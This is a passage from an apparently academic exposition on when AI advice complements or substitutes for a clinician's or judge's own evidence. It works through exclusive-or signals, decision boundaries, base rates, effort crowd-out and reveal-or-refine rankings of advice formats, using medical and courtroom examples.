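Universal substitutes are rare because they require an equality. The second signal must add no information after the extreme realization, and almost any small change in the probabilities breaks this condition. If the second signal would move the belief from 90% to 91%, the two signals are complements in a decision with a threshold of 90.5%. A reversal of meaning depends on inequalities, so it usually survives small changes. In the marker example, the markers would still be universal complements if the probability of disease with two raised markers were 39% or 42% instead of 40%.

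Reversals are still uncommon. Two signals with two realizations each can combine in four ways, some of which raise the probability of disease above the prior while others lower it. A reversal requires that exactly two combinations raise it and that these two lie diagonally opposite each other in the two-by-two table of combinations. Only two of the six possible pairs do.

With most AI advice, a positive label and a positive finding together make the disease more likely than either does alone. This always happens when their errors are unrelated. Such signals never reverse each other's meaning, so they cannot be complements in every decision if each is informative alone. They can be substitutes in every decision only if some result proves that the patient is sick and some result proves that the patient is healthy. Whether an ordinary label with unrelated errors complements or substitutes for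 the finding therefore depends on the decision.

Even the label that repeats the clinician's mistakes is not a substitute for the reading in every decision. When the label and the reading disagree, which happens for 8 patients in 100, the label is always right. Suppose the safe option is worth 0.95 instead of 0.75. The label alone is 85% reliable and the reading alone 77%, so neither changes the clinician's choice. With both, the clinician can act with certainty for those 8 patients, which raises the payoff from 0.95 to 0.954. The two signals are therefore complements in this decision, though the gain is tiny.

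That example also shows that the universal definition can be too strict in practice. A single unusual decision with almost nothing at stake can disqualify a pair of signals that are substitutes in every decision a hospital actually faces. The classification also doesn't measure how much a signal adds, so a universal substitute may add far more than a universal complement.

### More states and more realizations

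With more than two states or more than two realizations per signal, the explicit conditions that Börgers and colleagues give are only necessary ones. Their coin-toss result still applies in full, but checking it takes more than looking at a small table.

With more than two states, the two-state conditions must hold for each pair of states. For example, a patient may have pneumonia, tuberculosis or neither. In one possible decision, the choice of action affects the payoff only if the patient has one of the two diseases, so only evidence that separates pneumonia from tuberculosis matters. Signals that are universal complements or substitutes must keep that relation in this decision, and also when each disease is compared with neither. Two AI findings would not be universal complements if each reversed what the other indicated about pneumonia versus tuberculosis, but they simply reinforced each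 other on whether the patient was ill at all.

The argument about extreme beliefs also applies here, so universal substitutes can never jointly produce a belief outside the range that the single signals span. But signals that stay inside that range are no longer guaranteed to be universal substitutes. Suppose that in one case in ten both the clinician and the AI learn the answer for certain, and that in the rest they have only the two markers. Either can now reach a probability of 0% or 100% alone, so their joint evidence can't go further. With a payoff of 1 for a correct diagnosis, the expected payoff is 0.50 with no signal, 0.595 with one and 0.73 with both. The AI's signal adds 0.095 alone and 0.135 beside the clinician's, so the two are complements in that decision.

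When there are only two states, the general check can be done with simple decisions between two actions, each with its own threshold probability for switching from one action to the other. Guo and colleagues compare signals this way. If one signal is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it ranks at least as high in the Blackwell order. This lets them rank signals by what they add to existing human decisions without choosing a payoff. The same approach works for the two coin-toss signals. With the biopsy payoffs, the threshold is the fixed score for not doing a biopsy. Someone could vary it from 0 to 1 and compare V(1,2) + V(none) with V(1) + V(2) at each value. If the first sum is larger at some thresholds and smaller at others, the signals are neither complements in every decision nor substitutes in every decision.

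### Exclusive-or

The pattern of agreement and disagreement in the marker table is a noisy version of the logical *exclusive-or*, which is true when exactly one of two yes-or-no facts is true.

Suppose a surgeon needs to know which kidney has a tumour. The scan shows the tumour on one side, but some scans have been stored as mirror images. An AI system flags mirrored scans and does nothing else. If the scan is flagged, the tumour is on the opposite side from the one shown. The flag reveals nothing about the tumour to someone who has not seen the scan, so if the AI had to report a probability for each kidney instead, it could report only 50%. If one scan in ten is mirrored, the surgeon's reading is 90% reliable alone and certain with the flag. If half are mirrored, the reading is worthless alone but still certain with the flag.

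Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner extended the theory to any number of signals. In the basic version of their definition, signals are complements if each is worth at least as much when more of the others are available. For two signals, this is the same inequality as before. Anunrojwong (2018), in *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes*, found that the signals that are complements in this sense in every decision are variants of exclusive-or.

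The exact result applies when the signals together determine the state, each signal has two realizations and makes a difference in at least some circumstances, and every combination of realizations is possible. The signals are then universal complements exactly when the state is their exclusive-or or its opposite. With three or more signals, the state depends on whether the number of "yes" signals is odd or even, so even one missing signal can leave the state uncertain.

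Anunrojwong also allowed the state to be partly random. If the state follows the exclusive-or rule with some fixed probability and the opposite rule otherwise, the signals remain universal complements. No other random mixture of rules gives universal complements for every choice of mixing probabilities. The two markers do not fit this version, because the chance of disease is 40% when both are raised and zero when both are normal, and a fixed probability would make those figures equal. They are still universal complements by the reversal condition. "Variants of exclusive-or" therefore describes the general pattern well, but the theorem does not cover every noisy pair of signals that are universal complements.

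Exceptions also arise when some combination of realizations can never occur. Suppose the clinician needs to know whether the amount of a drug in a patient's blood is within the effective and safe range. One signal shows whether the amount is above the lower limit, and the other shows whether it is above the upper limit. No patient can be above the upper limit and below the lower one. If 30 patients in 100 are too low, 40 are in range and 30 are too high, guessing "out of range" for everyone is right for 60. Either signal alone increases that to 70, and both together increase it to 100. Each signal therefore adds 0.10 alone and 0.30 when added to the other, and the two are universal complements.

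The alert and the all-clear also came from two cutoffs on one scale, but they were universal substitutes because the disease becomes steadily more likely as the score rises. Two cutoffs are complements when the state instead depends on whether the score is in the middle of the scale. So knowing that each signal is a label from a cutoff is not enough to tell whether the signals are complements or substitutes.

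Anunrojwong became interested in these structures through prediction markets, where traders bet on an outcome and prices combine the traders' information. When the traders' signals are complements, each trader gains by waiting until the last opportunity to reveal information. If the signals are universal complements, no scoring rule can prevent this delay.

### The conditions applied to advice formats

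The table applies these conditions to the formats in the examples. In each case the reader makes ideal use of everything available.

| AI's advice | What the clinician already has | Relation across all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Label or heat map computed from a film | Everything in the same film | Substitutes; the advice adds nothing |
| Probability | A label computed from that probability | Substitutes; the advice may add a lot |
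| High-risk alert | An all-clear from the same score | Substitutes |
| Label with unrelated errors | An imperfect reading | Neither |
| Label that repeats the clinician's mistakes | The reading from the scan example | Neither |
| Artefact flag unrelated to the disease | A reading of the scan | Complements |
| Artefact flag more common in sick patients | A reading of the scan | Neither |
| Marker that indicates disease when it disagrees with the clinician's | The other marker | Complements |

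Reliability warnings are the most natural candidates for universal complements, but only if they are unrelated to the state. The motion artefacts in the Danish stroke study were related to it. Raw evidence can also be a universal complement if its meaning depends strongly enough on what the clinician has found, as the second marker's does.

A courtroom warning can fail the condition in the same way as the artefact flag. A note that a past conviction is unverified complements the file in every decision if such notes are equally common among defendants who would return to court and those who would not. If poor records are more common among defendants who have moved between states, and those defendants miss court more often, the note is also weak evidence that the defendant will not return. Whether it then complements the file depends on the judge's options and their consequences. Shah, Mandal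 and Azhar (2026) study this narrower question in *All Substitution Is Local* by fixing one decision and asking at which beliefs two signals are substitutes.

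## How stakes, base rates and timing change the answer

Chen and Waggoner (2017) argue in *Informational Substitutes* that signals are complements or substitutes only relative to a decision. A commuter wondering whether it will rain learns little from the temperature or the dew point alone, but a lot from seeing that the two are close together, so the signals are complements. They are substitutes when the commuter is choosing a coat, because either number gives most of the answer and the other adds little. Similarly, an investor considering a fund of technology shares can judge the sector from the share price of either of two companies, but an investor choosing between those companies needs both prices.

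Most pairs of signals are neither complements in every decision nor substitutes in every decision. Whether AI advice complements or substitutes for private information in a particular hospital or court therefore depends on circumstances such as how harmful each kind of mistake is, how common the condition is, and whether people can still look for more evidence after the advice arrives.

### Definitions tied to one decision

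Chen and Waggoner's weakest definition matches the test in the biopsy and scan examples, except that it allows ties. It treats each signal as a single unit, which can mislead when a signal contains several pieces of information.

Chen and Waggoner show this with an abstract example that can be put in medical terms. Suppose a clinician must choose between two drugs and decide which kidney to operate on. The clinician's file contains a blood test that settles the choice of drug, and a scan of the kidneys. As in the earlier kidney example, half of the scans are mirror images. The AI's report repeats the blood test result and states whether the scan is a mirror image. Without any information, the clinician has a 50% chance of getting each decision right.

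A small change in payoffs can turn substitutes into complements, even when the information stays the same. If the right drug scores 1.1 and the right kidney scores 1, the AI's report is worth 0.55 alone, because it settles the choice of drug. It adds only 0.50 when the decision-maker already has the file, because it then settles the choice of kidney. The report is worth less with the file than without it, so the two are substitutes. If the right drug scores 1 and the right kidney scores 1.1, the report is worth 0.50 alone and adds 0.55 to the file, so the two are complements.

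Under the *moderate* definition of substitutes, each signal must add no more value for someone who has all of the other signal than for someone who has only a summary of it, whatever the summary. A summary is anything that a fixed rule can compute from the signal. The *strong* definition also covers summaries with random noise, and so every garbling. The definitions of complements replace "no more" with "no less". The report and the file are neither moderate substitutes nor moderate complements, because with the original scores the report adds nothing for someone who has only the blood test, 1.05 for someone who has only the scan, and 0.50 for someone who has both.

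If the developer removes the repeated blood test, the report's standalone value falls from 0.55 to zero, but it still adds 0.50 for the clinician. If the developer removes the note about the mirror image instead, the report is still worth 0.55 alone but adds nothing for the clinician. Chen and Waggoner make the same point about a seller who can hide part of a signal. The weak definition is enough for a hospital choosing among finished formats, but a developer who can still decide how much of the output to show needs one of the other definitions.

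The stronger definitions also allow fewer claims that hold for every decision. Chen and Waggoner prove that signals are moderate substitutes in every decision only if each signal alone provides as much information about the state as all of them together.

### A signal that never changes the decision alone

Some evidence is too weak to change a decision by itself. A judge may read a file that contains minor points for and against release and decide to release the defendant whatever those points are. The file then has no standalone value in that decision, so V(H) = V(none). As the forecast example showed, a signal with no value alone can't be a substitute for another, so the file and any advice F are at least weakly complements. A general proof takes two lines:

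V(F,H) ≥ V(F), because an ideal reader can always ignore H.

V(F,H) − V(H) ≥ V(F) − V(none), because V(H) and V(none) are equal.

The proof makes no assumption about how the two signals relate, so their errors may be unrelated, partly shared or identical. The proof also works with F and H exchanged, and therefore covers formats such as the artefact flag.

The result allows ties, so even a useless signal passes the test, and the proof cannot be used to identify valuable advice. The result does imply that if two signals are strict substitutes in a decision, each must be able to change that decision on its own.

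### Crossing a decision boundary

Shah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by tracking how a person's beliefs change. Each belief about the state has a best action. Beliefs with the same best action form a region, and the borders between regions are *decision boundaries*. Shah and colleagues prove that consulting one source can reduce the value of another only if some result from the first moves the belief across a boundary.

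Their proof splits the effect of source i on the value of source j into two forces. The *substitute force* measures how far source i settles the decision. It equals the expected loss from sticking with the original action after seeing i, which is the same as i's standalone value. The *complement force* measures how much i adds for someone who will also see j. The change in j's value is therefore

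[V(i,j) − V(j)] − [V(i) − V(none)].

This is the marginal value of i given j minus the standalone value of i. If i alone never changes the action, its standalone value is zero. Its marginal value cannot be negative, so i cannot reduce the value of j.

The paper illustrates this with three states and three actions. The states could represent a patient with pneumonia, tuberculosis or neither, and the actions could be giving the pneumonia drug, giving the tuberculosis drug, or watching and waiting. The right drug scores 12, the wrong drug 0 and an unnecessary drug 3. Watching and waiting scores 9 if the patient has neither disease and 3 otherwise. Source i is a test for pneumonia and source j a test for tuberculosis. Each test is positive in three-quarters of patients with its disease and a quarter of patients without it.

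| Initial probability of pneumonia, tuberculosis, neither | Value of i alone | Value of j alone | Value of j after i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11, 2/11, 8/11 | 0 | 3/44 (0.068) | 15/176 (0.085) |
| 1/4, 1/6, 7/12 | 11/16 (0.688) | 1/16 (0.063) | 9/64 (0.141) |
| 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | 5/2 (2.5) | 5/2 (2.5) | 3/32 (0.094) |

In the first row, the patient probably has neither disease. The pneumonia test can't change the decision to wait by itself, but it increases the value of the tuberculosis test by a quarter. If the pneumonia test is negative, which happens about 70% of the time, the main question left is whether the patient has tuberculosis or neither disease, and the tuberculosis test is worth 0.121. If the pneumonia test is positive, the tuberculosis test can no longer change the decision and is worth nothing, so its average value across both results is 0.085.

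In the last row, pneumonia and tuberculosis are equally likely, and both tests help with the same choice between two drugs. The tuberculosis test is worth nothing after a positive pneumonia test and little after a negative one, because a negative result already leads the clinician to favour the tuberculosis drug. Its average value falls from 2.5 to 0.094.

In the middle row, the two tests are complements even though either can cross a boundary and change the decision alone. The pneumonia test mainly helps the clinician choose between waiting and the pneumonia drug, and the other test between waiting and the tuberculosis drug. Seeing the first more than doubles the value of the second. Shah and colleagues suspect that sources tend to be complements when they cross different boundaries and substitutes when they cross the same one, but they have no precise rule.

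The paper's theorems hold for correlated sources, but the quantities in them have their intended meaning only under *conditional independence*, which means that among patients with the same condition, one test's result doesn't help predict the other's. Shah and colleagues define the value of j after i using j's usual error rates, whatever i has shown. If a clinician and an AI tend to misread the same scans, the AI errs more often than usual when the clinician is wrong, so the definition doesn't give the AI's real marginal value. The two-line proof avoids this problem because V(F,H) is the value of the actual pair, including their shared errors.

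The formula in Shah and colleagues' appendix stays the same when i and j are exchanged, so i cannot be a substitute for j while j is a complement to i. This contradicts their suggestion that it could be.

The argument about boundaries applies only when the decision-maker chooses from a limited list of actions. If a clinician can choose any dose on a continuous scale, even weak evidence usually changes the best dose slightly, so there is no range of beliefs in which that evidence is worthless on its own.

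### Rare and common diseases

In Amin and colleagues' example, a disease affects one person in a thousand. One positive finding, or flag, raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two raise it to 83.1%.

The jump is large because the clinician and the AI each flag 70% of sick people but only 1% of healthy ones, so each flag multiplies the odds of disease by 70. The odds are 1 to 999 before any flag, 70 to 999 after one, and 4,900 to 999 after two.

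That jump requires the two parties' errors to be unrelated. If they always flagged the same people, the second flag would leave the probability at 6.5%. The flags would then be no help, alone or together, with a decision that requires a probability of 50%. They would still pass the test for weak complements, but only because the values being compared would all be zero.

The stakes determine how high the probability must be to justify action. With payoffs like those in the biopsy example, that probability must exceed the fixed score for not acting. The table shows the total gain per 100,000 patients for an ideal reader.

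| Prevalence | Probability needed to act | Gain from one flag alone | Gain from adding it to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0 | 19.5 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 37.9 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 50% | 3,050 | 605 |

The first row might describe an operation, which the clinician should order only when disease is more likely than not. In this case the flags are complements. The second row might describe a cheap follow-up test that is worthwhile at a 3% risk. One flag is enough to order this test when there is no second opinion, but if a second opinion raises no flag, the risk is only 2.1%. The second opinion therefore helps mainly by cancelling unnecessary tests, and the flags are substitutes. At this prevalence, the flags change from substitutes to complements when the risk needed to justify acting rises above about 4.4%.

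The third row has the same payoffs as the operation, but the two parties are now in a clinic where one patient in ten is sick. A single flag now raises the probability of disease to 89%, and the flags are substitutes. With a 50% threshold, they are complements at prevalences from about 0.02% to 2.1%. Below that range, even two flags are not enough to justify action.

Signals can become complements again when a disease is very common. If 80% of patients are sick, the clinician acts by default. The absence of one flag lowers the probability to 55%, which does not change the decision, but the absence of both lowers it to 27%, which does. Whether the signals are complements therefore depends on whether one signal alone can move the probability from the prior past the decision boundary.

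These shifts are consistent with the earlier result that prevalence doesn't change a pair's classification across all decisions. That classification covers every threshold, and across all thresholds these two flags are neither complements nor substitutes.

The scoring rule can also change whether two signals are complements or substitutes. Under the *log score*, a person's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. Chen and Waggoner prove that conditionally independent signals are always strong substitutes under this rule. The clinician's flag and the AI's flag would therefore be substitutes under the log score at any prevalence, even in a hospital where they are complements for deciding whether to operate.

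By contrast, Chen and Waggoner find that signals that are independent before anyone knows the state are complements under both the log score and a squared-error score. In the original scan example, the artefact flag and the clinician's reading are independent in this way, since artefacts are equally common whether the reading is "disease" or "no disease".

### How good the alternative is

In that scan example, the flag was more useful to the clinician than the label that shares the clinician's errors. This depended on the payoff of the further test, t, which was 0.75. A quick, painless and accurate test might have a t close to 1, while a slow or risky one might be little better than guessing.

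| Payoff t of the further test | Label alone | Label added to the reading | Flag added to the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |

For a clinician who has the reading, the flag beats the label only when t is between 0.70 and about 0.94.

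The lower limit comes from the 40 patients in 100 whose scans have artefacts. The clinician reads 20 of these scans correctly. Testing all 40 patients instead scores 40t points, a gain of 40t − 20. The label corrects 8 misreadings, a gain of 8 points. The two gains are equal when t is 0.70. With a worse test, the clinician still knows from the flag which readings to doubt, but has no good way to act on that doubt.

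There is an upper limit because a very good test is the right choice for almost everyone. Once t exceeds 0.77, a clinician with only the reading tests every patient, so advice helps only by identifying patients who can safely skip the test. The flag identifies 60 patients with clean scans, whose readings are 95% reliable, and gains 0.95 − t for each. When t is above about 0.84, the label identifies only the 8 patients for whom it disagrees with the reading. It is certain to be right about them, so it gains 1 − t for each. The two gains are equal when 60 × (0.95 − t) = 8 × (1 − t), which gives a t of about 0.94. Above that, the label's 8 certain diagnoses gain more than the flag's 60 diagnoses that are 95% reliable.

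The flag's lead is largest, at about 0.055, when t is 0.84. Two hospitals with the same AI system, equally skilled clinicians and similar patients could therefore need different formats because one has faster access to a follow-up test.

The table also shows that whether the label and the reading are substitutes or complements depends on t. They are substitutes when t is below 0.77, neither from 0.77 to about 0.84, and complements above that, though the gains are small. This agrees with the two-line proof, since a reading that can no longer change the decision on its own must be at least a weak complement to the label.

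If the label's errors are independent of the clinician's, however, the label adds more than the flag until t reaches about 0.949, when neither adds as much as 0.001. A better or worse follow-up test can reverse the ranking of the flag and the label that shares the clinician's errors, but it has little effect on the ranking of the flag and an equally accurate label with independent errors.

### Evidence gathered after the advice

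The calculations so far treat H as fixed. In practice, a risk score can affect whether a clinician goes on to order tests or read old records. More information can't reduce an ideal reader's payoff when the rest of the evidence stays the same, but this guarantee does not apply when advice causes someone to gather less evidence.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models an ideal reader who sees the AI's advice, chooses how much to investigate, and then acts. Investigation has a cost equal to the expected reduction in some measure of the reader's uncertainty. The reader maximises the payoff of the final action minus this cost. The paper measures decision quality by the payoff of the action alone.

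In its main example, 30% of patients have a mild condition, 10% have a severe one, and 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Treatment scores 1, 3 and −3 respectively, and no treatment scores 0. Treating everyone would average −1.2, so without any information about individual patients, the best policy is to treat no one.

Without AI advice, the clinician finds it worthwhile to investigate before deciding. The average decision quality is then 0.364, and subtracting 0.244 for the investigation leaves a net value of 0.120. With an AI system that identifies every severe case without error but provides no other information, the clinician treats the severe patients immediately, which contributes 0.300. The other patients have a one in three chance of the mild condition, and the possible benefit of finding it no longer justifies investigating, so the clinician stops investigating and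 leaves them all untreated.

Decision quality falls by almost 18%, from 0.364 to 0.300, because the earlier investigations had also found some mildly ill patients who benefited from treatment. Net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because there is no longer any investigation effort to subtract. Whether the advice has done harm depends on whose gains and losses count, since the clinician saves effort but some mildly ill patients no longer get a useful treatment. A hospital that measured only the AI's accuracy would not detect that loss.

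In the same model, such losses can't occur when there are only two states, whatever the actions and payoffs. Advice about whether a patient has one particular disease may reduce investigation, but it can't lower average decision quality. With three or more states, advice can settle one question and leave too little at stake to justify investigating the others.

Advice can also redirect investigation instead of stopping it. Chen and colleagues describe a triage system in which a correct classification earns 30 points for a patient in any of three serious categories and 5 for a patient in a routine one. Some advice makes the routine category more likely for most patients, and the person then gives less attention to telling the serious categories apart. Decision quality falls from 4.594 to 4.567, a loss of under 1%, so the example shows that the effect is possible but not that it is large.

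More informative advice can make decisions worse. Suppose the AI shows the harmful message for only some patients and gives no advice for the rest. As the share of patients with the message rises, decision quality falls. If the AI then starts replacing the message with the full truth, which is even more informative, decision quality recovers and eventually exceeds its original level. Decisions are worst when the advice is informative enough to discourage investigation but not enough to replace it. Chen and colleagues also find that making advice easier to interpret can lower decision quality, again because people investigate less.

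Experiments confirm that people put in less effort when they receive advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true, with or without an AI's probability assessment. With the assessment, participants used outside sources about 9% less, clicked through to Google about 11% less, and took 45 seconds per statement instead of 48. A display with only three possible assessments reduced effort by about the same amount.

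Accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduction in effort lowered accuracy only slightly. The result fits the theorem, because each statement is either true or false, so the problem has only two states. But it isn't a clean test, because the participants, unlike an ideal reader, also gave the AI's assessments too little weight.

The reduction in effort can be larger in professional work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled how people put in less effort as AI quality rises, so that a better algorithm can produce worse combined results. He tested the model in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. According to Agarwal and colleagues, more precise AI assessments reduced effort in that study by nearly 40%.

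### Advice that people expect later

The effect can reverse when people must gather evidence before the advice arrives. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, tested this with 156 students in Guatemala and the United States. Each student guessed whether a jar was red or blue, knowing that 60 of its 100 balls matched its colour. Everyone saw four randomly drawn balls for free, though the timing varied, and could buy up to five more draws.

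A student who has seen three red balls and one blue, and will get no more free draws, has a 69% chance of being right by guessing red. One or two more balls cannot justify switching to blue, so the student should buy at least three or none. A student who has seen two red balls and expects two more free draws also has a 69% chance with red, but a single purchased ball could combine with the free ones to change the guess. The expected free draws make a small purchase worthwhile, so free and purchased draws are complements here.

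The students behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. When different students faced the two situations, 53.5% bought at least one draw if free ones were still to come, compared with 34.5% if none were. When the same students faced both, the figures were 40.8% and 31.3%. If the balls they had already seen were evenly split, or they had not seen any, the promise of free draws made them buy less. A student with no preference between the colours gains from even one ball, so they don't need free draws to make a small purchase useful.

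By analogy, a clinician who leans towards one diagnosis might investigate more if an AI reading is due later, while an undecided one might wait for it. The jar experiment supports this only indirectly. It also suggests that extra effort may not improve decisions. Aycinena and colleagues found that students who leaned towards one colour and expected more free draws bought more information than students who had already seen all their free draws, but their guesses were no more accurate.

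## Rankings of formats that hold whatever the human knows

A developer usually sells the same AI system to users who hold different evidence. One clinician has examined the patient before the advice appears and another has only a referral letter, so the developer must choose a format without knowing the user's evidence H. Comparing formats A and B for a particular user only requires comparing V(A,H) with V(B,H), because both marginal values subtract the same V(H). For some pairs of formats, A is worth at least as much as B for every H and every decision, but for other pairs the developer needs to know something about H.

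### Three safe cases

In the simplest case, the system computes B from A, for example by applying a cutoff to a probability to produce a label. A user who has A and H can compute B too, and can then do whatever a user with B and H would do. So V(A,H) is at least as high as V(B,H), whatever H is.

By the same reasoning, Guo, Ustun and Hullman's result about explanations also holds for readers with private information. An explanation method always gives the same explanation for the same inputs and prediction, so an ideal reader who has the inputs and prediction can regenerate the explanation. It therefore adds nothing, whatever H is.

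B may also be A with noise added. If the noise is unrelated to the state and to H, a user with A and H can add equivalent noise and do as well as a user with B and H. For example, a language model may turn an AI system's findings into a written report and choose some of the wording at random. The randomness is unrelated to anything a clinician knows, so the findings are worth at least as much as the report.

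The noise must be independent of the state and H jointly, which is stricter than being independent of each separately. In the original scan example, the artefact flag is independent of the disease alone and of the clinician's reading alone. But it shows when the reading is unreliable, which made it worth 0.10 to the clinician.

The last safe case requires conditional independence. Suppose that A ranks above B in the Blackwell order and that, among patients with the same condition, H is independent of each format's output. Seeing H then changes the user's prior probability of disease, but not the error rates of A and B among sick patients or among healthy ones. The Blackwell order holds for every prior, so A is still worth at least as much as B after any H.

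### Equal accuracy, different errors

Without conditional independence, the Blackwell order is not enough, because it ignores how a format's errors line up with the human's.

In the scan example, where a further test pays 0.75 and the clinician's reading is right 77% of the time, the 85% accurate label that shares the clinician's errors gives a payoff of 0.85. Suppose another label is right only 82% of the time, but its errors are unrelated to the clinician's. Out of 100 patients, this label and the reading are both right for 63.14 and both wrong for 4.14. An agreed diagnosis is right 94% of the time, so the clinician acts on it. For the remaining 32.72 patients the two disagree, and the label is right in only 58% of those cases, so the clinician orders the test. The payoff is

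V(B,H) = 0.6314 + 0.3272 × 0.75 ≈ 0.877.

The less accurate label is therefore worth more to this clinician. Yet it ranks lower in the Blackwell order, because flipping an 85% label at random in 3 cases out of 70 turns it into an 82% one. The table includes two more labels for comparison.

| Label | Payoff alone | Payoff with the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 85% accurate, shares the clinician's errors | 0.85 | 0.85 |
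| 85% accurate, unrelated errors | 0.85 | 0.888 |
| 82% accurate, unrelated errors | 0.82 | 0.877 |
| 82% accurate, a randomly flipped copy of the label in the top row | 0.82 | 0.824 |

The safe cases explain two of these rankings. The two labels with unrelated errors are conditionally independent of the reading, so the more accurate one ranks higher. The flipped copy ranks below its original because the flips are unrelated to everything else. But the two 82% labels, which are equal in the Blackwell order, differ by more than 0.05 when the clinician also has the reading. Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, isolate this effect for two human advisers by holding each adviser's accuracy fixed and varying how their advice is correlated.

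Software updates raise the same problem. A hospital might replace a label that is 82% accurate, with errors unrelated to the clinicians' errors, with one that is 85% accurate but shares the clinicians' errors. The benchmark score would rise, but the payoff from using the label together with the clinician's reading would fall from 0.877 to 0.85.

### Reveal or refine

A general rule has to account for how signals relate to each other. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, treat every signal as a function of the state and a random number x between 0 and 1, which stands for everything else that could affect the signal, such as image quality or luck. Suppose the clinician's reading is right when x is below 0.77. A label that is right when x is below 0.85 makes mistakes only where the reading does, while an equally accurate label that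 is right when x is above 0.15 makes mistakes only where the reading is right.

Format A is a *refinement* of format B if seeing A always tells you what B would have shown. A probability refines any label that the system derives from it by applying a cutoff. *Information hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2021) points out that "more informed" can mean either that A is more accurate than B or that someone with A knows everything that someone with B knows. The Blackwell order captures the first meaning, and refinement captures the second. If A refines B, then A also ranks above B in the Blackwell order, but the converse is false, as the 85% and 82% labels show.

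Brooks and colleagues proved in 2024 that signal A is at least as valuable as signal B, whatever the person's preferences and other signals, if and only if each realization of A reveals either the state or the realization of B. This condition is called *reveal-or-refine*.

The exception for realizations that reveal the state is necessary. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of one signal that reveals which of two states holds and a second, useless signal with ten equally likely realizations. The first signal doesn't refine the second, because it doesn't show which of the ten realizations occurred. But someone who knows the state has no use for that information.

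One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If A reveals the state, no other information could improve the decision. If it doesn't, someone with A and any H knows what B's output would have been, and so knows everything that someone with B and H would know.

A noisy copy of a label can be more valuable than the original for some H. Consider again the faulty connection that flips a 90% accurate AI label one time in ten, and suppose that half of the patients are sick and the payoff is 1 for a correct diagnosis. A colleague who has seen the biopsy result tells the clinician only whether the displayed label is right. If the clinician can see the displayed label, she now knows the diagnosis for certain. If she has the original label instead, she is still right only 90% of the time, because when the colleague says that the displayed label is wrong, the error is as likely to have come from the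 AI as from the connection. The colleague's remark is the H in this example, and it depends on the noise, so the example does not contradict the safe case for added noise.

An H of this kind exists whenever reveal-or-refine fails. Suppose some realization of A leaves both the state and B's message in doubt. Then two situations consistent with that realization differ in both the state and B's message. For example, the patient may be sick and B's message "high", or the patient may be healthy and B's message "low". Let H report "one of these two" in either situation and reveal the state otherwise. Someone with B and H always knows the state, but someone with A and H cannot tell the two situations apart, so B is worth more than A in a decision that depends on which of the two states holds.

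### Why weaker comparisons lead to the same condition

Other ways to compare two signals, A and B, are less demanding. *Sufficiency* requires that B add nothing about the state for someone who already has A. *Martingale dominance* requires that, among cases where B leads to a given belief, A leads to the same belief on average. The *Lehmann order* covers only decisions in which a higher state calls for a higher action, such as a larger dose for a more severe illness.

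Brooks and colleagues prove that each of these comparisons is equivalent to reveal-or-refine when it must hold whatever other signals the person has. If A does not satisfy reveal-or-refine, then adding the H from the proof above to B reveals the state, while adding it to A leaves some doubt. None of these comparisons ranks a signal that leaves doubt above one that removes it, so none of them holds once H is added. Conversely, if A satisfies reveal-or-refine, someone with A and H either knows the state or knows what B would have shown. B adds nothing in either case, so sufficiency holds, and the weaker comparisons follow.

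Sufficiency is the easiest of these to mistake for a robust ranking. Even if a heat map adds nothing to the predictions of someone who already has the AI's score, the score can replace the heat map for everyone only if it reveals the state or determines the heat map. Otherwise, some private information would make the heat map informative again.

### Scores, labels and highlighted features

To apply the theorem, a developer can ask whether a user could work out one format from another.

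| Format A | Format B | Does A rank above B whatever H is? |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Label from a cutoff on that score | Yes |
| Score rounded to the nearest 10% | Label from a 50% cutoff on the exact score | No |
| The factors behind a points-based risk score | The score | Yes |
| Score | Highlighted feature | Only if the score determines the feature |
| Score and highlighted feature | Either one alone | Yes |
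| New version of a label | Less accurate old version | Only if the new label determines the old one |

The "no" and "only if" answers assume that the formats leave some doubt about the state, as nearly all AI advice does.

Rounding a score can hide which label the patient would have received. Exact scores of 48% and 52% both appear as 50%, but only the second is labeled "high risk". When the user sees the exact score, the ranking holds whatever else they know.

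A judge who has the nine factors behind the Public Safety Assessment and knows its points system can calculate the score, so the factors rank above the score whatever else the judge knows. The reverse isn't true, because different criminal histories can lead to the same total.

Highlighting a feature is another way to pass on part of the AI's input. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that selects which features of a case to reveal in order to help a person decide it. A highlighted feature is often less informative about the state than a score, but the score is still not a safe replacement.

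Suppose a film shows either a shadow or fluid, and half of the patients with each abnormality have the disease. The AI's score is 60% if the abnormality is large and 40% if it is small, whichever kind it is. With a payoff of 1 for a correct diagnosis, the score alone is worth 0.60. The feature alone, "shadow" or "fluid", is worth 0.50, the same as no advice.

The clinician also knows which of two drugs the patient takes. One can cause harmless shadows and the other harmless fluid, and the two drugs are equally common among patients with each size and kind of abnormality. The disease is present in 20% of patients whose drug could explain the abnormality and 80% of the others. With the drug history and the feature, the clinician is right 80% of the time. With the drug history and the score, the clinician is right only 60% of the time, because the score doesn't show whether the abnormality is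 a shadow or fluid. If every large abnormality were a shadow and every small one were fluid, the score would determine the feature, and the ranking would hold whatever the clinician knew.

Showing both formats ranks above showing either one, since a user can ignore the part they don't want. A developer can therefore update a system safely by adding the new version's label and keeping the old one on the screen. This guarantee applies to an ideal user, but a real clinician may find a crowded screen harder to use.

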